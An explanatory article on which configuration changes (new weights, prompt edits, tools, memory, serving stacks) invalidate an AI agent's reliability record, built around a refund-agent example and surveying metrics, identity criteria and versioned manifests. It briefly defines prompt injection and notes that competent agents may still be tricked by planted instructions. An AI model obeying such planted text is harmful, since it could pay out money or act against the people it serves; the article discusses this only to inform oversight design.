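# Which configuration changes invalidate an AI agent's reliability record

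## What an agent's reliability record shows

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it take several steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code and move money. A company will often have an employee approve every consequential action at first, then loosen supervision as good results accumulate. An agent's *reliability record* is the log of its past tasks' outcomes and the conditions under which it produced them. *Earned autonomy* is permission to act with less human approval, granted because of that record.

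The record comes from a particular *configuration*, meaning everything that shapes what the agent does: the model, its instructions and settings, the software around it, the tools it can use, and the notes and documents it can read. The company keeps editing some of these parts and suppliers keep updating others, sometimes without telling anyone. After each change, somebody has to decide whether the old record still applies.

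Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent's log holds 1,000 refunds, and an employee approved all of them. In 10 cases, the shop paid the wrong amount or should not have paid at all. Based on this log, the shop now lets the agent pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. Larger refunds still need an employee's approval.

### One refund, from request to payment

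A customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The message first reaches the *scaffold*, or harness, the program around the model that builds its context, runs its tool calls, handles retries and determines when to stop. The scaffold assembles all the text the model works from, starting with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the operator or developer places before every conversation or task. It adds notes from *memory*, the information the agent saved during earlier tasks, such as a previous claim by the same customer. It searches the *retrieval corpus*, a collection of documents that includes the shop's refund policy, and pastes in the passages that match. It also describes the *tools*, the functions the model can call through the scaffold to look up an order, issue a refund or send an email.

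The scaffold then sends everything to an *endpoint*, which is a network address and a model name. The request includes *settings*, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and the maximum length of the reply. The *serving stack* is the hardware and software that run the model's *weights* (the numbers learned in training that define the model) and return text. If the shop rents its model, the weights and the serving stack belong to another company, and the shop sees only the text that comes back.

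The model's first output is probably a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until it meets an exit condition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a structured final output, an error and a maximum number of turns as common exit conditions.

When the model calls the refund tool, the call goes through the *guardrail layer*, which consists of the filters, classifiers and approval checks that can block or alter what the agent does. The shop's $200 limit is one of these checks. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger a further check or a handover to a person. The sample design in its guide screens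 incoming messages with two small language models, a moderation service and fixed rules. A guardrail layer can therefore have its own weights and prompts, which may change while the main model stays the same.

The $45 goes out, the agent perhaps saves a note to memory, and the log gains a line.

Developers differ on how much of this machinery to count as "the agent". The OpenAI guide names the model, tools and instructions as the three core components. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, include memory, skills and the agent's means of delegating work to other agents. The wide definition suits the refund case better because an outdated policy document can cause the agent to refund the wrong amount even when the model's weights haven't changed.

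### From log to permission

A useful log separates what the agent wrote from what it did. Anthropic calls the complete trace of an attempt the "transcript" and the final state of the environment the "outcome". An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a refund, the outcome is the amount that left the shop's account and the person who received it.

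The people or programs that grade an agent's outcomes can also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. A log can also omit an entire type of error. The shop's 1,000 entries are all refunds, so they don't include customers whom the agent wrongly denied refunds.

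Requiring fewer approvals as an agent produces good results is already standard advice. OpenAI recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Other proposals grant autonomy in stages. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels of allowed autonomy, from "hands on", where a person executes tasks by calling agents, to "mind off", where people only set policies. It predicts that most real applications will stay within the first three. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) assigns autonomy skill by skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization, while demotion is automatic when quality drops. Under such a scheme, the shop's agent could be allowed to issue refunds on its own but still need approval to cancel an order.

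Zhang and Zhang accept expanding an agent's permissions gradually, but only up to a fixed limit for each grant. Good results may earn the agent more permissions within that limit, but only a new decision by the user can change the limit itself. They object to letting performance raise it for two reasons. First, the test results and histories offered in support of extra authority often come from the session that would benefit from it. Second, an agent can be competent without being resistant to *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. A record of a thousand refunds to ordinary customers is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a message written to trick it.

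The argument is strong for deliberate attacks but weaker for ordinary mistakes, for which past results are the natural evidence. A ceiling on each payment also doesn't cap the total, since a thousand wrong refunds of $200 would cost the shop $200,000. Zhang and Zhang's formal model accounts for this by limiting the number of protected actions. They have not yet measured how often real agents outgrow their permissions.

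### Four dimensions behind one success rate

The shop's log shows a 99% success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a single such rate hides most of what an operator needs to know. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics for agents.

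| Dimension | What it asks | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of one task go the same way? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives a disturbance? | Tool and network faults; changed data formats and tool interfaces; rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence track its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
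| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how bad is the damage? | Compliance; harm severity |

Outcome consistency measures how repeatably an agent succeeds or fails on each task, which average accuracy doesn't show. The evaluator runs each of T tasks several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed on that task. The score is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)². It equals 1 when every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks, it scores 1. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, it scores (0.2)², or 0.04. An operator can route the tasks the first agent is known to fail to a person, but the second agent could fail on any task. Similarly, the shop's ten errors might all involve orders paid partly with gift cards, or they might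 be random.

Each robustness metric is accuracy under a disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. For predictability, the evaluator asks the agent how confident it is after each task. Calibration is good if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is good if the agent reports higher confidence for successes than for failures. A shop needs good discrimination to send only the doubtful refunds to an employee. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, using the squared gap between confidence and result.

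The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. If each of the shop's ten errors counts as a violation, the score is 0.9975 when all ten are low severity and 0.99 when all ten are high severity. Both scores look excellent, and they differ by less than 0.01, although a high-severity violation has four times the weight of a low-severity one.

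Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, and treat any decline in safety as a violation of a separate hard constraint.

The researchers applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Measured accuracy was markedly higher on the cleaned set, which shows that a reliability record depends on the benchmark's answer key. Each agent attempted each task five times, and further runs added rephrased requests, altered data formats and random tool faults.

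Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, even though the team set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. The agents handled technical faults well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Calibration improved in recent models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so upgrading to a stronger model could raise the shop's success rate and still make individual decisions less repeatable. On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. The study used a language model to judge safety, and it tested only one scaffold per benchmark, so other scaffolds could give different reliability profiles.

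The shop cannot get most of these measurements from its ordinary production log. Each customer's request arrives once, so the log has no repeated runs for computing consistency and no matched requests with and without a disturbance. To get these, the shop would have to replay old requests in a test environment.

### A record of one configuration

To an engineer, a system's reliability is the chance that it will do its job for a stated length of time, in stated conditions, without failing. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents do not yet fit this definition, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will meet, and the surrounding software, data and users change over time. They offer their metrics as a working measure until the field resolves these problems.

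The shop's record, likewise, is evidence only about the configuration that produced it, on the tasks that configuration handled. Ten errors in 1,000 requests suggest an error rate near 1%, allowing for sampling error, for that configuration and mix of requests. If the supplier replaces the weights, the log is still an accurate history, but using it to predict how the agent will handle the next refund requires an argument that the change left the relevant behavior intact. That argument will depend on whether "the same agent" means one with the same parts or one that behaves the same way.

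Rabanser and colleagues call for such an argument before deployment. They note that providers update models frequently, that each update can change reliability in ways that accuracy does not measure, and that even minor prompt edits can change behavior. As a research agenda, they propose running automatic regression tests for every dimension, with alerts for statistically significant shifts, and formally assessing how each change affects reliability, as safety reviews do in aviation and car making. Their experiments compare models and do not follow a deployed agent through an update.

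An owner may also not know that a change has occurred. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that staff in the legal department of a large aerospace company had built for sensitive work. When someone asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would receive the alert, nobody knew. Levy and Berger list updated weights, stale search indexes, altered tool interfaces and expired permissions as ways an agent can degrade without its owner changing anything. Their case is a single anecdote, but the mechanisms apply to any agent with outside suppliers.

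An agent's tasks can change while its configuration stays fixed. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing code on one machine to publishing it. Its components are identical, but errors now have larger consequences. If most of the shop's 1,000 refunds were under $50, they are weak evidence of how reliably the agent handles refunds of $190.

Giving an agent more autonomy is a configuration change. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares a code fix that a developer reads before accepting with an identical fix that an agent commits unreviewed. The unreviewed fix calls for stronger evidence about the severity of failures and the agent's stability, because nobody will notice a subtle error until it causes trouble. The paper's framework is conceptual, without experiments, but the same point applies to the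 shop. An employee approved all 1,000 refunds and may have corrected some of them before payment. If the log shows only what the shop paid, the 1% error rate reflects the combined work of the agent and the employee, and the $200 permission removed the employee. A log of what the agent first proposed would let the shop separate the agent's errors from the employee's corrections.

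## Whether sameness means the same parts or the same behavior

Suppose the shop corrects a spelling mistake in the refund agent's system prompt, and a month later its supplier installs new weights under the same model name. If an agent is defined by its parts, each change produced a different agent. If it is defined by its behavior, the spelling correction probably changed nothing, and the new weights may or may not have changed anything that matters.

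The same question comes up if the shop installs a copy of the agent on a second website and must decide whether the first site's log is evidence about the second. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, uses the philosophical terms *diachronic* identity for sameness over time and *synchronic* identity for sameness between two systems at one time.

### Component identity

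A configuration can be written as a list of components, C = (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), with one entry for the weights, one for the system prompt, one for each tool, and so on. Under *component identity*, C and C′ are the same system if and only if cᵢ = cᵢ′ for every i.

A program can check in seconds whether two systems have the same parts. It computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and compares the two lists of hashes. If the lists are complete and every entry matches, both systems have the same chance of taking each action on a given task, so the old record still applies as long as the tasks stay similar.

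The criterion is also very strict. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, discusses its philosophical counterpart, mereological essentialism, which holds that artifacts are identical only if they have the same physical make-up. He considers this view too strict to be useful, because only objects that never change could persist. The refund agent has the same problem if it saves a note to memory after each refund. Its 1,000 refunds would then have come from up to 1,000 configurations, and no record could cover more than one task. The shop could list the rule for writing notes and leave out the notes, but it would then be assuming that individual notes hardly affect refunds.

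An incomplete list of parts causes the opposite error, making a changed agent look the same. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent by its model, the external state that its deployer supplies (such as a persona, memories and standing rules), and the protocol for presenting tasks. Someone who compared two agents on these three entries alone could overlook a changed payment tool or serving stack, because a match shows only that the listed parts are the same. A shop that rents its model also cannot hash the weights if it has no access to them.

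### Behavioral equivalence

The alternative is to compare what the two systems do. Let D be the distribution of tasks the agent will meet, such as the shop's usual mix of refund requests. For each task x, find the set of actions A on which the two systems' probabilities differ most. C and C′ have *behavioral equivalence* on D, within a tolerance ε, if

average over x from D of max over A of |P(A | x, C) − P(A | x, C′)| < ε.

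A looser version compares only failure rates and requires |f(C) − f(C′)| < ε. If the task and the actions together determine whether the agent failed, the stricter version implies this one, but not the reverse. Two agents could each get 1% of refunds wrong, one by mishandling gift cards and the other by paying some customers twice. Sending every gift-card order to an employee would protect the shop from the first agent's errors but not the second's.

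Defining sameness by behavior fits what the shop cares about. Under this definition, a harmless spelling correction doesn't make the agent a different one. A two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of results plausibly came from the same source, can also reveal a change in a component that nobody listed.

Kang and colleagues used failure rates to test whether agents stayed the same after their model was replaced. They gave the same persona and the same three memories of resisting pressure to three openly available models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each agent faced 96 variants of 12 multiple-choice compliance scenarios, each scenario from a different regulated field. The researchers ran each variant five times and sent a message challenging the agent's first decision. They also repeated the whole set in a fresh session to measure *rerun noise*, the variation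 in results when an unchanged agent repeats the same tasks.

Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Rerunning the same agent changed its compliance rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. The team called a difference between models "drift" if it exceeded rerun noise and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Showing equivalence instead requires the whole interval to fit inside the tolerance. The last three columns below show the results of that test on the published intervals.

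| Model swap | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Drift? | Equivalent within 2 points? | Within 4? | Within 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Kang and colleagues conclude that swapping GLM and DeepSeek preserved the agent's identity on this measure. That conclusion is too strong because the interval allows for a change of 3.5 points. With a tolerance of 7 points, even the two swaps they counted as drift would pass. The right tolerance depends on the stakes. For a shop with a 1% error rate, a tolerance of 4 points would let that rate rise to 5%.

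Whether an agent counts as the same also depends on what the evaluator measures. Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. In every run, a separate model judged the answer a strong or absolute commitment to compliance. An evaluator who tested only these statements would have found no difference between the three models.

Rare failures are even harder to detect with a retest. Suppose new weights introduce an error that sends one refund in 1,000 to the wrong person. A retest on 300 refunds would contain no such error about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If all 300 test cases are domestic orders, the retest provides no evidence about foreign orders unless the shop has another reason to think the agent treats them alike.

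Identity is transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Ferrario (2025) points out that criteria based on distance easily break this rule. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, the shop could accept an update that raises the error rate from 1.0% to 1.4%, then another that raises it to 1.8%. Each update is within the tolerance, but together they raise the error rate by 0.8 points, so the last version is not equivalent to the first. The shop can guard against this by comparing every new version with the configuration that produced the record.

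Ferrario restores transitivity by replacing distances with levels. Under his definition, two AI systems with the same function are identical if they have the same documented commitments, such as accuracy and fairness, and the same overall "trustworthiness level". In his toy example, the level is 1 for accuracy of at least 90%, 0.5 for accuracy from 70% up to 90%, and 0 below that. The boundaries between levels produce odd results. An agent that falls from 99% to 91% accuracy makes nine times as many errors but counts as the same system, while one that slips from 90.1% to 89.9% counts as a different system.

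### Whether an agent has an identity to preserve

Both criteria assume there is a definite agent to compare. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) disputes this. It sets out four conditions for treating something as one agent. An observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings (identifiability). The agent must hold together within a session (continuity) and across sessions (persistence), and its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other (consistency).

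They argue that language models undermine these conditions in four ways. A model keeps no record of one call when it handles the next. Its output is partly random. Small changes in wording can greatly alter the output. The model also deals with the world only through text, so an ambiguous or malicious phrase can change the situation it appears to be in. Scaffolding such as a memory store helps, but the store only adds text to the model's next input, and the model can still contradict that text. If two agents share a model and some of their memories, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of the same agent.

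One objection is that only functionality matters. Perrier and Bennett accept that the problem may matter little in some uses and that its extent is largely an empirical question, but they expect it to matter for complex, high-stakes planning.

Some of their four properties threaten a reliability record more than others. Randomness is compatible with a stable error rate, just as a biased coin can land differently from toss to toss and keep its bias. The lack of internal memory even helps, because the next action then depends only on the weights, the serving stack, the settings and the text that the scaffold sends, all of which someone could in principle log. Sensitivity to wording is more serious, because the shop cannot confirm that an edit is harmless by reading it. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents did worse when a request was only reworded.

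Other philosophers have asked which part of an AI system would be the individual, if there is one. The candidates in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) include the model, the hardware running it, a "virtual instance" of the model in one conversation, and a "thread", which is a sequence of instances that take over the conversation from one another. If a service switches to a different model in mid-conversation, the virtual instance ends but the thread continues. The paper favors the virtual instance. If that is right, the shop's 1,000 conversations involved at least 1,000 individuals. The log is still good evidence about the next refund if they all ran on the same configuration, so the shop can leave the question about minds open.

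A familiar manner is also a poor guide to whether an agent has changed. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) examines how users recognize an unfamiliar reply as typical of Anthropic's model Claude. He argues that different systems can have the same character and that one system's character can change. An employee who notices that the refund agent's emails sound the same as before has learned little about which weights produced them, and even less about whether the refunds are correct.

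Perrier and Bennett's own response is to measure identity. In *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), they define an agent's identity as the set of attributes that stay within a tolerance over a chosen period:

{aᵢ : d(aᵢ at time t, aᵢ at time t′) ≤ ε for all t and t′ in the period},

where d is a measure of distance. They propose a score for each of their four conditions and a fifth for recovery, meaning how far corrective prompts bring a disturbed agent back to its starting state. The identifiability score, for example, is the share of fresh copies of an agent that give the expected name or role when asked. The continuity score is the share of questions about earlier parts of a session that the agent answers correctly.

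The persistence score can be high even when gradual updates keep moving an agent away from where it started. The score compares each session's self-description with the next one's and divides the distance between them by the largest distance between any two sessions. If an agent drifts steadily in one direction over eleven sessions, each step is a tenth of the total distance, so the agent scores about 0.9.

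The experiments used simulated agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments because the agents did not reliably state their assigned names and roles, but planning was strong when they had tools. In one experiment, persistence was perfect with and without a retrieval-based memory, but plans were worse with the memory. Perrier and Bennett conclude that the relationship between identity scores and planning "is not straightforward". The same model wrote the agents' profiles, simulated the agents and judged the results, so the experiments are weak evidence about agents in general. The shop has no reason from them to trust an agent more or less because of its identity score.

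The definition is more useful than the scores, because the evaluator chooses the attributes. These could include the agent's name and its error rate on refunds under $200.

### Sameness relative to a claim

A single verdict on a whole system can be too coarse. Ferrario (2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. During a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians find that the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families. Ferrario's criterion implies that it is probably no longer the same system, unless its documentation provided for these changes. The hospital could reasonably judge accuracy and explanations separately, and conclude that the accuracy figures still hold but the earlier evidence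 about explanations does not.

In Ferrario's other case, two face-recognition systems for airports are equally accurate, but one is faster. Officials consider them the same because passengers are queuing anyway. Ferrario holds that the difference in speed matters only if the systems' documented commitments include speed.

Both cases suggest defining sameness relative to a claim. Take a claim about some quantity q, such as the agent's error rate on refunds under $200, and let S be the set of components that can affect q. If configurations C and C′ match on every component in S, then q is the same for both, and the old evidence still supports the claim even if other components changed. If they differ on something in S, the owner needs new evidence that q is still within tolerance. The owner compares parts first because that takes less work, and needs to compare behavior only if a part in S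 has changed.

Consider two claims about the refund agent:

- No single payment above $200 goes out without an employee's approval.
- The agent proposes a wrong refund in about 1% of requests.

If a fixed rule in the payment software enforces the limit, the first claim depends on that rule and on the agent having no other way to pay. New weights don't affect the first claim, but they invalidate the second until the shop retests it, because they affect every proposal. If a programmer rewrites the payment rule, the first claim needs a new test, while the second remains valid as long as the rule's messages never reach the model.

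The wording of a claim can change what it depends on. "No customer receives more than $200 without approval" resembles the first claim, but it also depends on the weights unless the rule adds up payments to the same customer. Without that check, a new model might split a $300 refund into two payments of $150.

It is hard to know what belongs in S, because any text that reaches a language model could affect any of its decisions, and the effect can vary by model. When Kang and colleagues removed the persona and memories from their agents, Gemma's compliance fell by 5.8 points, but they detected no effect on GLM or DeepSeek. A shop that had shown its agent's memory notes to be irrelevant under one model would have to check again after switching models.

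An agent can also have a rule without applying it. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish information that is stored from information that is active when the agent acts. Suppose one policy passage limits refunds to 30 days and another excludes gift cards. The agent might retrieve the two passages at different steps and never have both in its input when it decides on a refund.

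The paper proposes two scores. Weak persistence is the share of time windows in which every rule is active at some point, and strong persistence is the share in which all the rules are active at once. If one rule is active only on even steps and the other only on odd steps, weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0. The paper is theoretical and has no measurements from deployed agents, but it identifies a dependency that an owner could easily miss. A new retrieval setting can invalidate a claim about gift-card refunds even if no policy document has changed.

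Asking the agent is not enough to establish what a claim depends on. In another of Perrier and Bennett's examples, an agent says it never stores personal data while its memory module writes full transcripts to disk. Whether the privacy claim is true depends on that module, whatever the system prompt tells the agent to say.

A cautious owner would therefore treat everything that reaches the model as relevant to any claim about the model's decisions until a test shows otherwise, and would record these judgments in a dependency table. Claims that fixed code enforces can have far fewer dependencies listed. The owner should also write the claims before a change occurs, because anyone who writes them afterwards can pick the ones that survived. In the airport case, the vendor defended a higher fee for the faster system by citing its own index of "system operational adequacy", which gave credit for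 speed.

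## Recording the configuration under a versioned identity

The shop can compare two configurations part by part only if someone recorded the parts before any of them changed. A *configuration manifest* is a machine-readable list of every component in a configuration, with a version or hash for each. The shop gives each manifest a revision number and adds that number to every line of the refund log, so anyone can later find the refunds the agent handled under a given configuration.

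The date of a refund isn't enough to identify which configuration of the agent handled it. When Anthropic updated its Claude Research agent, it ran the old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic gradually to avoid interrupting agents in the middle of a task (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*). Two tasks from the same minute during that update could have come from different versions.

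### What a model name fixes

A shop that rents its model knows the model only by name, and providers promise different things about different names. A *snapshot* is a release whose weights the provider says will not change, and its name often contains a date. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a different release. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest snapshot of that version. In 2025, Anthropic told customers that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release, and it recommended specific versions for production. An application that requests an alias can therefore receive new weights without anyone at the shop making an edit. A hash of the shop's settings file would stay the same, because the file still contains the same alias.

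A model name does not reliably indicate whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. Anthropic has left dates out of its model names since the Claude 4.6 generation, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is still a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update on June 24, 2026 to the "`chat-latest` snapshot", a name that points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. The name `gpt-5.6` is also an alias, and OpenAI routes its requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page recommends snapshots to keep "performance and behavior" consistent, but its list of "snapshots and aliases" contains only one name, `gpt-6-astra`. The manifest should therefore include what the provider promises in writing about the name, and the date on which someone read that promise.

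Even a true snapshot holds constant only part of what the vendor runs. Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its ID and weights stay the same, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Snapshots also expire, so pinning one lets the shop postpone a change of weights and prepare for it, but not avoid it. According to a customer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, OpenAI has given notice that it will shut down four dated GPT-5 snapshots on December 10, 2026.

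A provider can also return a code that identifies the configuration on its side. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced `system_fingerprint`, a short string that arrives with each response and changes when OpenAI changes its systems. Microsoft offers the same field and describes it as representing the backend configuration. The shop can tell from a new fingerprint that something changed on the provider's side, but not what changed.

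Early users reported problems with the fingerprint field. One developer reported in *AI model fingerprints are not unique* that four requests to the dated model `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` returned one fingerprint three times and another once, perhaps because two backends were running at the same time. Another developer, in *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, received no fingerprint. These anecdotes are old, and OpenAI has since archived its guide, so an operator should first check whether the current endpoint returns the field. If it does, the operator should log it with every response, because a single value in the manifest would miss changes between requests.

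### Hashes of prompts, tools and containers

The shop has better evidence about the files it holds, because it can hash them itself. A matching hash doesn't show that the file is any good, or that the agent is using it.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for banks, addresses the second problem. It proposes a prompt registry that stores every version of the system prompt with its hash. Each time the agent runs, a program hashes the prompt in use and compares the result with the registered hash. If they differ, the program sends an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.

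Their default settings check the prompt at every run only for the riskiest agents. Medium-risk agents get a daily check and low-risk agents a weekly one, so a low-risk agent could work for a week under an unapproved prompt. The registry could also raise false alarms. If the shop's prompt includes today's date, its hash changes every day. The shop can instead hash the template, with a placeholder for the date, and log the inserted value separately, but then the registry no longer checks that value.

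To detect model changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose polling the provider for a new version hourly, daily or weekly, depending on risk, and suspending the agent when one appears. Polling finds only the changes that the provider reports. The whole scheme is a recommendation. Their simulation of 17 agents used synthetic data and no language model, and it didn't test the prompt registry.

Tool definitions need a hash as well, because the model reads each tool's name, description and argument format. That hash doesn't cover the code behind the tool, so the refund tool's hash can stay the same even if the payment company changes how it handles partial refunds.

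The scaffold usually runs in a *container*, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. A container's digest is a hash of that package. It identifies the package more precisely than a label such as "latest", which a developer can move to a new package at any time, much as a provider moves an alias. The digest doesn't cover outside services or settings that the program reads when it starts.

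### Fixed revisions and release baselines

Separate hashes are more useful when combined into a description of the whole agent. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) adapts the methods software engineers use to track releases. Every prompt, tool, model and policy has a permanent ID. Any edit creates a new revision with its own ID and hash, and leaves the old revision unchanged. A *release baseline* is a fixed set of revisions that make up one configuration. For example, revision 14 of the refund agent might consist of revision 7 of the prompt, revision 3 of the tool definitions, and so on.

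ACM also stores which items depend on which, and a program uses these links to work out what a change could affect. When the shop edits the prompt, the prompt gets the status "Local", and the agent and workflow that depend on it get the status "Propagated". Let ι⁽ᵏ⁾ be the list of every revision's status after step k. The program repeats

ι⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Prop(ι⁽ᵏ⁾)

until a step changes nothing. It always reaches that point, because the list is finite and a status can only rise. The type of link determines what passes along it. A blocking link can take the dependent item out of use until someone reassesses it, a warning link only flags the item for attention, and an informational link passes on no impact.

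This procedure could automate the dependency table from the previous section, but it would miss any dependency the table omits. If nobody recorded that the gift-card rule depends on a retrieval setting, the procedure won't flag the rule when that setting changes.

ACM is a Python prototype that can read configurations from three agent frameworks, and Quessadda-Vial doesn't present it as a production platform. Its tests covered 27 scenarios on each framework, with expected results taken from ACM's own rules. They can therefore show that the code follows the rules, but not that the rules catch the changes that matter. Simple prompt versioning is much more mature, and all five commercial and open-source platforms that Quessadda-Vial compared offer it, but none has a built-in immutable baseline for the whole configuration.

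### Sealed records of single runs

A baseline describes what the shop meant to run, so the shop also needs a record of each task to show what the agent actually ran. *NovaFabric*, open-source software described in a technical report by its developer (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), saves each run as a "capsule", a folder containing the model calls, tool calls and details of the software environment. It intercepts the calls directly, so it doesn't depend on the scaffold's own logging. For a run in a container, it also saves the container's digest.

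After the run, NovaFabric hashes every evidence file and writes the hashes into the capsule's main file. An operator who turns on sealing adds three protections:

- A digital signature over the main file. Anyone who edits an evidence file breaks its hash, and anyone who then corrects the hash breaks the signature.
- A timestamp from an outside service.
- An entry in an append-only log whose top-level hash depends on every earlier entry.

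A valid signature proves only that the signer had a certain key, so the verifier separately reports how firmly that key is tied to a known person or organization. An intact timestamp proves little without a reason to trust the service that issued it. The seal can't show which weights the vendor used. It preserves the model name and the response as NovaFabric saved them, after a built-in scanner has blanked out any passages it recognizes as secrets.

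The software is available, but sealing is off by default. If the recorder fails, the agent normally keeps working and the capsule records the gap. The capsules contain full prompts and responses except for what the scanner blanks out, and the scanner misses passwords and most personal data. A shop that records refund conversations this way would store its customers' details and need extra masking.

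### Identifiers that outsiders can use

The payment company may also want to know which agent is asking for money. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each *instance*, which is roughly one conversation with one user. It has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, and it holds or links to information about the instance, such as documentation and past incidents. A new underlying model requires a new system identifier. A fine-tuned model, meaning one with further training, also requires a new identifier, which links back to the original. A saved conversation keeps its ID when reloaded, but regenerating a reply creates a branch with a new ID.

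The scheme is only a proposal. Chan and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. They suggest encryption and digital signatures as defenses. Authentic IDs can still carry outdated information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original documentation.

Later work refines the idea only slightly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one organization's systems, from global ones that work across the internet. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an IP address may not reliably identify an instance. For the shop, an instance ID works well for tracing one disputed refund, but it can't define the record, because nearly every refund would have a different ID.

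### A manifest for the refund agent

Standard formats for such lists already exist. A software *bill of materials* lists a program's components, and two of the standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) reports that these versions, CycloneDX ML-BOM and the SPDX AI profile, also list models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. The paper also describes a working tool, kBs-aibom, that generates CycloneDX lists for running agents and marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved.

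In the refund agent's manifest below, "declared" means that a vendor says so, "unresolved" means that the shop doesn't know, and "checked" means that the shop can confirm the entry from its own files or logs. The first two terms are borrowed. The values are invented, and the hashes are cut to their first characters.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `refund-agent`, revision 14, replaces revision 13 | Checked |
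| Requested model | `claude-sonnet-5`, through Anthropic's own endpoint | Checked |
| Weights | No hash; Anthropic promises one fixed version per ID | **Declared** |
| Serving stack | Router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, versions unknown | **Unresolved** |
| Reply limit | 800 tokens (pieces of words) | Checked |
| Temperature | Not set, so the vendor's default applies | **Declared** |
| System prompt | Template revision 7, hash `4be1…` | Checked |
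| Tool definitions | Order lookup, refund and email, hash `a07c…` | Checked |
| Payment service | Version 2026-05, run by the payment company | **Declared** |
| Scaffold | Container digest `91d3…` | Checked |
| Payment rule | $200 limit, hash `c65f…` | Checked |
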